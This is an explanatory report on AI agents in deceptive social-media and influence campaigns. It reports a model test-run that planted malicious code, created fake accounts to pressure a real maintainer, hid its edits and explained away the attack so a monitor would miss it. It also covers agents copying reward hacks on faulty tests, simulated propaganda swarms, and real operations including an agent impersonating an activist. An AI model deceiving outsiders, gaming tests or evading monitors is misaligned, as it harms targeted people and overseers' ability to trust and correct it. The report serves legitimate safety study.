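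In the worst run, between July 25 and 28, 2026, Mythos 5 picked a real open-source project on GitHub, looked up its maintainers and proposed a change that contained malicious code. It then created several fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

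Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but its instructions also didn't forbid deception, because UK AISI had not thought that a model with safety training needed to be told. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. These problems explain only part of the agent's behavior, since it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

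In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it honestly believed they were, the incident would be weak evidence of deception. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used replays to test whether it did. They stopped the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code, condensed its history into a summary, and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real outsider. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access. In separate copies, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

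When asked about an attack, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would be harmful and out of scope once it had about four added facts. In the middle of a task, it went on with the attack in all 25 replays, even with 16 such facts. It also gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated, often pointing to a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep one. Every clearly bad argument that the researchers found favored continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that help finish a task, but they admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

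This matters to anyone trying to catch misconduct by reading an agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the attack, because the agent had already explained it away in the reasoning the monitor read.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

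| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a correct statement that the tool results were fabricated. The table also understates the creation of fake identities, the behavior that matters most on social media. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in only 8% of its runs but created a fake identity in 27%.

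### From a security test to a promotion task

Like fake fans of a bad product, the fake accounts in the GitHub case made it look as if several independent people wanted something, so that one real person would give in. The incident shows that a capable model can come up with this method by itself and use it against a stranger when its goal is hard and other approaches have failed. One of the agents also left messages on GitHub telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did.

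It doesn't show how often an agent would do this while promoting a museum. Deception is a normal part of hacking exercises, so the setting suggests it. The filters were also off. An agent that can't find the protected data has failed, but one that gains only three followers today can post again tomorrow, so it may never face the same pressure. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about tasks outside security. But a promotion agent has no set end point and may run for months, which gives a rare behavior many chances to appear. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the issue as important for long unsupervised tasks in general.

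Such conduct seems to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records, including security tests, other evaluations and training runs. The search found four cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system, all in security exercises from one supplier, and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about break-ins but less informative about a fake fan or an inflated claim, which might not have counted as serious enough to report.

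In a case outside any test, an OpenClaw agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a maintainer turned it down. According to Anthropic, the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind. It did this without hacking, using only the ability to write and publish, which every agent with a social media account has. The AI Village agents' invented partnerships and repetitive messages were milder cases.

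### Can rules or honesty training hold the drift back?

The operator can forbid all this and choose a model whose developer has trained it to be honest. Both help, and a plain rule helps more than one might expect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with the 16 facts, Mythos 5 went on with the attack in 3 of 25 replays, down from all 25. Evidence that the maintainer was real had not stopped any of the attacks. The rule might have worked better in the operator's own instructions than among the agent's notes, where it was placed in this test. Still, 3 in 25 is a high rate for an agent that makes dozens of decisions a day.

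A rule also has to name what it forbids. The museum can ban fake accounts, bought followers and unsolicited messages because other people's agents and marketers have already tried them, but it can't list tactics nobody has thought of yet. A general instruction to be truthful covers more cases but is weaker. El and Zou had told their models to stay truthful, and Qwen's disinformation still nearly tripled. That instruction also wouldn't prevent the feud with the next town or the kittens, which involve no false statements.

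The main evidence for honesty training comes from the newer Claude models. A fall from 60% to 1% or less within a few months is large, and if training caused it, developers may be able to fix this sort of behavior fairly quickly once they know about it. But the newer models are also better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the fall to better training. Anthropic and the Institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

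In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites more recent figures showing that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the models would have behaved worse without that awareness. The operator of an agent that runs a real account needs to know this, because the agent will presumably see fewer signs of a test.

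A model that behaves well in one area may not behave well in another. Opus 5.5 never attempted the attack in the Institute's challenges, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it handled requests about influence operations worse than Opus 5 did in longer conversations. Going along with a user's bad request is different from thinking up a bad method unprompted, but a museum choosing a model for its honesty would want to know about both.

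Even when a model rarely writes misleading drafts, choosing the draft with the highest expected engagement makes misleading posts more likely. Suppose training cuts the share of misleading drafts from 5% to 1%. If the museum had the new model write 20 drafts for every post and chose among them this way, 4.5% of its posts would be misleading, almost as many as if it had published the old model's first drafts. To keep the benefit of the training, the museum would have to ask for fewer drafts or choose between them on some basis other than expected engagement.

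## How agents run many accounts as one campaign

Suppose the town library and the heritage railway also open labelled accounts, each with its own agent, and join the museum in promoting a summer festival. The agents can split the work, with the library's agent answering questions about history and the railway's agent answering those about trains. If they share a memory file, the railway's agent doesn't have to find out for itself that visitors always ask about parking. A shared calendar lets them spread their announcements over the week. When one account posts something, the other two can repost it to their followers.

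A campaign adds division of roles, shared memory, coordinated timing and mutual amplification to what a single account does. None of these is dishonest in itself. The baby food company that invents two hundred local mothers would use all four, but its readers would think the mothers were unconnected.

Ten people on a parents' forum might recommend the baby food and ten advise against it. If ten of the invented mothers, a twentieth of the company's accounts, also recommend it, readers see 20 recommendations and 10 warnings.

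The recommendations also seem to be better evidence than they are. Suppose a parent is twice as likely to recommend a good baby food as a bad one. Ten independent recommendations then multiply the odds that the food is good by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten recommendations from the manufacturer's software leave the odds unchanged, because the software would have written them whether or not the food was good. A reader who can't tell the difference will be misled even if the food is organic and the comments are false only about who wrote them.

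At the prices assumed earlier, an agent on an open-weight model costs about $1.10 a day, so two hundred would cost $220 a day. One employee at $20 an hour costs $160 for an eight-hour day. The company would still have to obtain two hundred accounts and keep them from being suspended, which may well be harder than paying for the agents.

### The argument about AI swarms

The best-known warning about such campaigns is a January 2026 article in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that has persistent identities and memories, pursues shared objectives while varying its tone and content, adapts to reactions in real time, needs minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

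"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" lists five capabilities that make swarms of AI agents more dangerous than older botnets. Agents could coordinate without waiting for orders. They could map online communities and tailor appeals to each one. Their posts could vary enough to get past detectors that look for copied text and synchronized timing. Agents could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work best. Finally, they could stay in a community for years and slowly change how its members talk.

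The main predicted harm is what Schroeder calls "synthetic consensus", which he describes in UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) as "the illusion that everyone agrees". The article also predicts coordinated harassment that drives critics out of public life, separate false realities for different communities, and doubts about courts and election officials that make emergency rule seem acceptable. Swarms could also fill the web with text that ends up in the training data of other AI models.

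The evidence is strongest for the individual parts of this argument. In laboratory studies, models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' software will collect them. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) also describe a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

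The forecast is that somebody will combine the parts and the result will change politics. But the *Science* article calls its harms "conditional claims", and its co-author Jonas Kunst says "We're not predicting outcomes" in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). Whether such a system would change politics depends largely on why the Internet Research Agency had no detectable effect on opinions in 2016. Agents would solve the problem if the agency's staff were too slow and expensive, but cheaper tweets won't help much if tweets rarely change political opinions.

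Two of the predicted harms also work against each other, because fake crowds are persuasive only while people trust crowds. Kevin Leyton-Brown, another co-author, expects people to trust unknown voices less, which would help celebrities and hurt grassroots movements. The invented mothers would then sell less baby food, but real mothers with a complaint would also have more trouble getting anyone to believe them.

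By October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and their co-authors still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. (The Iranian and Chinese campaigns that Frenkel, Tan and Volz describe are the likeliest exceptions.) Their paper sets out four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Run the campaign |
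| Coordinated personas | Keeps up many distinct identities | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to results | Supervise less |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate objectives | Little or nothing |

The fourth level is speculative. A set of accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule doesn't count as a swarm. The researchers expect mixed teams first, in which people provide local knowledge and trusted accounts and models produce content in bulk. Models are weaker in many African languages, for instance, so a campaign in those languages would need local help. The same weakness makes automated moderation in those languages less reliable.

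### Does a campaign need a planner?

Agents can take instructions from a central planner or coordinate among themselves. A planner can read the results from every account and tell each agent what to do next. This keeps the message consistent, but the planner has to read everything, and one bad decision affects every account. Without a planner, a thousand agents would need 499,500 private channels to connect every pair, whereas a planner would need only a thousand. But agents on a social platform can also coordinate by reading one another's public posts, which requires no private channels. Schroeder and colleagues expect a mixture, in which agents adapt locally and occasionally check in with a central node.

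Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested how much organisation agents need to act as one campaign. They built a simulated version of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, told in their prompts that they were state-sponsored operators promoting a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. The researchers ran the 50-round simulation ten times under each of three conditions.

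In the first condition, the campaign agents had a shared goal but didn't know who their teammates were. In the second, the prompt listed their teammates. In the third, the agents also held a private discussion every five rounds. Each agent proposed three ideas, and a separate agent picked the five most popular and sent them back as the team's strategy.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates named | Strategy discussed |
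|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Possible links between campaign agents that they used | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| Similarity of their original posts (1 = identical) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average size of the chain of re-shares and replies from a campaign post | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

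Orlando and colleagues emphasize that naming the teammates worked nearly as well as discussing strategy. But the first column is at least as striking, because 83% of campaign agents' re-shares went to teammates even when the agents had only a shared goal. If they had re-shared posts from accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%, since each agent had 9 teammates among 49 other accounts. The agents were all pushing the same hashtag, so they presumably found one another's posts worth sharing without knowing who was on the team.

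The prompt in the second condition named the agents' teammates, but it also ordered the agents to coordinate with them and told them that "Coordination is not optional". This order appears in the paper's appendix, although the paper describes the conditions as differing only in the information available. The rise from 83% to 96% may therefore come from the order as much as from the names. The paper doesn't report a version that named the teammates without the order, which would have separated the two effects.

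The experiment also didn't include a real central planner, since the agent in the third condition only counted the others' proposals. The results compare a team that holds meetings with teams that don't, so they don't show whether a central planner would have done better than either.

The campaign's effect on the simulated public was modest. Ordinary agents re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the first condition, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. They commented no more often, and the attention wasn't spread across a wider audience. These figures exactly match those in an earlier version of the paper, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025). That version was based on only three runs of each condition, so the figures in the newer paper may be out of date.

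The pattern was broadly the same in a larger simulation with 100 campaign agents among 500, where agents that knew their teammates formed more links than agents that didn't.

### A simulated campaign from start to finish

Orlando and colleagues compared ways of organising a campaign, but never ran their simulated platform without one. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) also ran their simulation without a campaign. Their simulated campaign has ten stages: studying the audience, devising narratives, setting up accounts, publishing the first material, relaying it through other accounts, joining ordinary conversations, amplifying, giving the audience time to absorb the message, adapting, and evaluating the result. A manager agent reads progress summaries and sends private guidance to the operator accounts, but can't post itself.

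Each main experiment consisted of 13 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had 10,000 simulated civilians, and the active run also had the manager and 1,000 operator accounts. The campaign's goal was to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects in one experiment, and to reduce trust in public institutions in the other.

The simulation gives every civilian a score from 0 to 10 on each opinion. When a civilian sees a post, a language model rates it, and a fixed formula sets the change in the score:

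change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

The repetition factor shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again. In a made-up example, a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, trust in the source is 0.5, the civilian's weight and the repetition factor are both 1, the update rate is 0.1, the direction is +1, and the judge's confidence is 0.8. A civilian at 5.00 would then move by 0.02, to 5.02.

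To measure the campaign's effect, the researchers took the average change in the active run and subtracted the average change in the matched run without a campaign. Support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, while trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant, but the largest was only about 3% of the scale.

The campaign moved opinions in the intended direction, but this was almost inevitable, because the formula changes a civilian's score whenever the judge rates a post relevant and persuasive enough, and the 1,000 added accounts all pushed the same way. The differences between the campaigns are more informative. About 90% of the exposures in the experiment on public institutions changed a score, compared with about 30% for the other two opinions. By the end, 43% of the civilians' measured posts were about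 public institutions, whereas only 3% in the other experiment were about trust in Russia and 1% about eating insects. Perhaps people, or models playing people, find more reasons to discuss the government than eating insects.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of coordination, because the comparison runs had no operators. To learn what the manager added, the researchers would need a run with 1,000 operators and no manager. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They also ran a campaign with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, which shows that the software can handle a simulation of that size.

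### How much carries over to real platforms

The simulated campaigns controlled a large share of the accounts on their platforms: one in five in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, and one in eleven in the main runs of IO Factory. On a platform with 100 million accounts, an operator would need about 9 million to reach one in eleven. A real campaign could reach a similar share of one small forum or reply thread, so the simulations are probably a better guide to those than to a national debate.

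Orlando and colleagues' platform had no moderators and never suspended anyone. It also filled half of each agent's recommendations with posts from randomly chosen accounts that the agent didn't follow, so a new account had an audience from the start. New accounts on real platforms often have no audience, as the AI Village agents found. A campaign whose accounts mostly re-share one another's posts can generate a lot of activity that hardly anyone outside the campaign sees.

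In both simulations, the same model played the campaign and the public, and in IO Factory it also judged how persuasive the posts were. A model may find its own style of argument more convincing than people would, so the simulations could overstate how readily people would respond. They could also understate what a current agent can do, because stronger models than Llama 3.3 70B are now available, and several smaller models that Orlando and colleagues tried often struggled to write suitable campaign posts.

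Given these limits, Luca Luceri, one of Orlando's co-authors, seems to be right only in a narrow sense when he says in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that the threat is "already technically possible". Agents can coordinate their posts without a person directing each one. That doesn't show that the posts persuade anybody, and Orlando's paper warns against reading its results as estimates of real-world impact.

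Data from real platforms suggest that coordination alone doesn't guarantee reach. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) studied 49,331 retweet chains from the 2019 UK election. They calculated how many ordinary users the coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in each chain, and found that the accounts' actual influence was limited. Results varied widely across 19 retweet networks from state-backed campaigns, and the accounts in several campaigns were placed as well as, or better than, an equal number of the network's most central accounts.

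Di Marco and colleagues estimated the state-backed campaigns' influence by simulating how a message would travel through the real networks, with the same chance of passing along every link. Even for successfully placed accounts, this shows only how far a message might spread, not whether people would believe it. But the results suggest that two equally well-coordinated campaigns could have very different reach, depending on where their accounts are in the network.

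### How one account's trick spreads to the rest

Running many accounts also makes it more likely that some agent will find a dishonest trick that earns views, such as making up a cure for the plague. Suppose an agent running one account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a trick each day. Over 30 days, its chance is about 3%. If 50 agents each run an account and search independently, the chance that at least one finds a trick is 78%. If they share a memory, the other 49 can then read about it.

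Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy such tricks, using programming tasks rather than social media. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually labelled each piece as accepted or rejected.

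These results all come from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used for about four fifths of the agents:

| What the agent had to go on | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
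| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. But agents could learn a working method even from a rejected cheat, and many used it. Even without an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

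In a social media campaign, a view count could serve the same purpose as the "accepted" label. If the shared memory lists the invented plague cure next to 40,000 views, every agent that reads it learns how the trick works and that it attracts views. Telling the agents to be truthful might not prevent this, since Vaid's agents had clear instructions too. Checking for duplicate posts might not help either, because in the first experiment the idea spread even though every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

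Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was labeled. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The neighbors' effect may be smaller than this gap suggests, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more cheating and more cheating neighbors. The experiments with planted records don't have this weakness, and they also suggest that agents cheat more when they see others cheat.

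Several results are more encouraging. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Of the fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't, so the habit mostly didn't carry over. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid's agents also had no honest way to pass their test, whereas an agent promoting a museum can still get views with an honest post.

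Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. In an experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 after two. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, most agents cheated even after a warning. On a social platform, a popular post can get thousands of views within an hour, so the other agents might well see that the trick had worked before anyone objected to it.

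## What agent-run campaigns have done so far

In 2025, Anthropic caught a network that sold political influence to clients. Its operators had used Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the comments and decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic has since caught larger and more sophisticated operations, nine of which it describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

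In the 2025 case, the software chose many of the actions, but the clients decided which political positions it promoted. Other campaigns automate only the writing, so "autonomous" does not describe all of them. A campaign can also reach a large audience without influencing it.

There is less evidence about who decided what in other campaigns discovered in 2025. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) relays findings by Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital threats. The group found more than 50 fake X profiles, probably run by Israel, that urged Iranians to revolt. The network dated from 2023 but did almost nothing until January 2025. Some of its activity seemed timed to match Israel's military campaign against Iran that June, which suggests that people were deciding when to post.

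Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covers leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These internal documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy planned than of what its accounts achieved.

### The New York Times account

Frenkel, Tan and Volz made the boldest claims about autonomy in an article published in *The New York Times* on September 18, 2026. They reported that state-backed groups in Iran and China, and two private firms in Israel, had built agents from Chinese open-weight models. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a summary of the article, the campaigns used hundreds of agents. The agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current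 events, and coordinated their messages.

Unnamed US officials are the main source for how much the agents did. In The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT*, the officials describe agents that handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. In The Express Tribune, officials and researchers make the weaker claim that agents handled "nearly the entire process". Neither version mentions choosing which country to target or which opinions to promote, and presumably people did both. The campaigns were relatively crude, but they mattered because they showed that freely available models could do work that used to need many people.

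IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, is the best documented case because one of its founders answered questions. According to The Jerusalem Post, IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Co-founder Maor Sellek said this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns". Posting on both sides is consistent with that explanation, but also with an attempt to start arguments.

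Sellek's details don't fit the claim that agents handled every stage. IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and then gave the agents control of them, so people obtained the accounts. Only about 1,000 worked. The agents used those to comment on posts and boost engagement, and Sellek said they weren't very successful.

Data from X also suggest that few state-backed operators let agents create accounts. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russia and China each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase. The number of posts from these accounts halved over the same period. The company, a contractor, concludes that operators are mostly reusing old accounts for new campaigns. Its count includes only accounts that somebody has recognised as fake, so it would miss any agents that pass for ordinary users.

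### One Iranian network or two?

In August 2026, a month before the newspaper article, Meta, in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), described a network of 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. It closely resembles the Iranian campaign in the article:

| | Campaign in *The New York Times* | Network that Meta removed |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Americans | Americans |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
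| Identities | Ordinary people in major US cities | Activists, students and designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta |
| Posts | Memes, criticism of the Republican Party | Memes, anti-Republican views, immigration, Israel and the Palestinians |
| Approach to public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians |
| Period | First half of 2026 | Investigations mainly in the first half of 2026 |
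| Role of AI | Agents in nearly the entire process | Some AI-generated content |

These are almost certainly the same accounts. Meta also removed an Iranian network with about 77,200 Instagram followers, but that network targeted Azerbaijan. The article's count of "hundreds" of agents is consistent with Meta's 35 accounts because the article's count covers several campaigns on at least four platforms.

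The descriptions of the network differ in the last row of the table. Meta's description attributes the posting, the tagging and the running of the meme accounts to "operators" and doesn't mention agents, though it adds in brackets that AI generated some of the content. Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that it has not yet seen the groups it tracks deploy agentic AI "extensively at scale".

Both descriptions could be accurate. A platform can see what an account does, but not necessarily whether a person or a program decided to do it. Intelligence agencies may have had access to the operators' own systems, but the officials have published no evidence from those systems. Their claim that agents ran this network is therefore supported only by their own statements, and Meta's report neither confirms it nor rules it out.

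The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta as finding that automated systems now produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but it leaves out the next words, "per unit of output". The shortened quotation makes Meta seem to give more support than it does to the idea that campaigns run on their own. If someone spends an hour setting up a program that then posts 10,000 comments, each comment takes about a third of a second of human effort, but the person may still have chosen the target, the message and the accounts.

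Meta's clearest example of automation is a different network, based in Israel and apparently working for several clients. It had 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and 4 Facebook Pages. The operators set up main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post, which made the main accounts look popular. The operators called this "Mother-Child".

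About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. The automated comments may have helped attract them, but Meta doesn't estimate how many would have followed the accounts without them. Meta also doesn't name a company, so it is unclear whether the network belonged to either of the Israeli firms in the newspaper article.

### Four campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic and Meta see opposite parts of a campaign. Anthropic can see what operators ask Claude to do, but not what happens to the results after they leave Claude. Four of Anthropic's nine cases show how differently operators divide the work.

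One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh ran the simplest campaign, making fake news in support of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. A program called fake_news_3.py used Claude to generate fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. This material passed through a series of cloud folders, and the operator's system turned it into audio and video. A second program queued the videos for YouTube on a schedule set at least a month ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which is what 100 batches would produce.

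The operation, which Anthropic calls semi-autonomous, needed very little attention, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the software read replies, compared view counts or changed its plans. Claude made up the stories, and the rest worked much like a bot that posts on a schedule. Videos queued a month in advance can't reflect what happens during that month.

In the second case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on and spread the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of around 127 per site.

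The agency's politics varied with the customer, according to Anthropic. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. Its evidence includes 318 articles about Congo (less than 4% of the output), most of which took the Congolese government's side. Stronger evidence comes from September 11, 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another. Many of the early fake followers of the network's X accounts also had ties to Congo.

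A third operator, which Anthropic linked to the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a complete election platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform combined about 1,000 fake X accounts with a fake news site and profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operator used Claude mainly to help build the software. Users of its dashboard could set how many artificial views a target should get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

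The dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official. Anthropic couldn't verify these figures, which included activity from the fake accounts, so the customer would have seen high numbers even if no Malaysian voters had read the posts.

The fourth case comes closest to an agent that deals with people. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of those involved worked for media outlets of the group's political wing. They shared an AI agent named Viktor. One of them had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, and told it that it was now him. They then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know an AI was involved.

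Viktor's memory files listed approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, much as a persona file would. With them, the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Still, this operation had the most elaborate human supervision of the four. A committee approved material, and drafts went from correctors to managers. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the chat messages before they were sent. Checking them would have been difficult in a live conversation.

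The table sets these four beside the earlier cases.

| Campaign | What people decided | What software decided | Accounts | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial network, 2025 | Political line | Wording; when to comment, like or share | More than 100 | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| Iranian meme network | Probably the target and political line | Nearly everything, according to US officials | 35 | About 79,400 Instagram followers |
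| Israeli comment network | Clients' messages, target countries, main accounts | Wording of comments | 1,259, plus 4 Pages | About 248,000 Instagram and 32,500 Page followers |
| IntelEye | Which accounts to buy, which model to use | Running the accounts | About 1,000 working | Not very successful, according to its co-founder |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Political line, batch size, schedule | Content of the stories | Unknown | Videos on several channels, no wider audience found |
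| French fake news sites | Political line, format | Wording of articles | About 70 sites and 320 X accounts | Little observable engagement |
| Malaysian platform | Targets, number of fake views | Rewriting news, routine account activity | About 1,000 | Unverified, mostly artificial |
| Impersonated activist | Identity, sources, rules, some approvals | Wording of conversations and posts | Unknown | A fake headline sent to more than 30 contacts; wider reach unknown |

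The campaigns on this list did not become steadily more autonomous. The 2025 network let Claude choose how to respond to strangers, while the Bangladeshi and French operators of 2026 used it to write text quickly. They may have had no use for an agent. An agency paid to publish slanted articles needs a lot of them, and software that decides what to do next would only slow it down.

### The Breakout Scale

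Anthropic rates most of its cases on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale's six categories are based on how far a campaign's material spreads beyond the accounts and communities where it started.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan political tweets |
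| Two | Several platforms without breaking out, or several communities on one platform | French news sites, Malaysian platform, impersonated activist |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Bangladeshi fake news, Iranian state institutions, campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social platforms | Russian operation in the Central African Republic |
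| Five | Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it | None |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or violence, or calls for violence | None |

A large campaign can still rank low on the scale. The French agency had 70 websites and nearly 9,000 articles, but Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond the agency's own accounts, so the campaign stays in Category Two. The Kenyan operator had Claude write batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. These stayed in Category One. The operator also used this method to promote shops.

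Some of the ratings look too high. Anthropic puts the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond those accounts, and it put the Malaysian platform in Category Two in a similar situation. The Bangladeshi operation probably belongs in Category Two as well.

The campaign with the highest rating was barely automated. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, gave Claude talking points and had it write scripts and posts for the station Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up the station in 2017. The station broadcast the material daily, and local news outlets carried it too. The campaign's reach came from a transmitter and an existing audience, neither of which an agent can easily create.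 Anthropic found that, across its cases, the campaigns that reached the most real people did so through state media.

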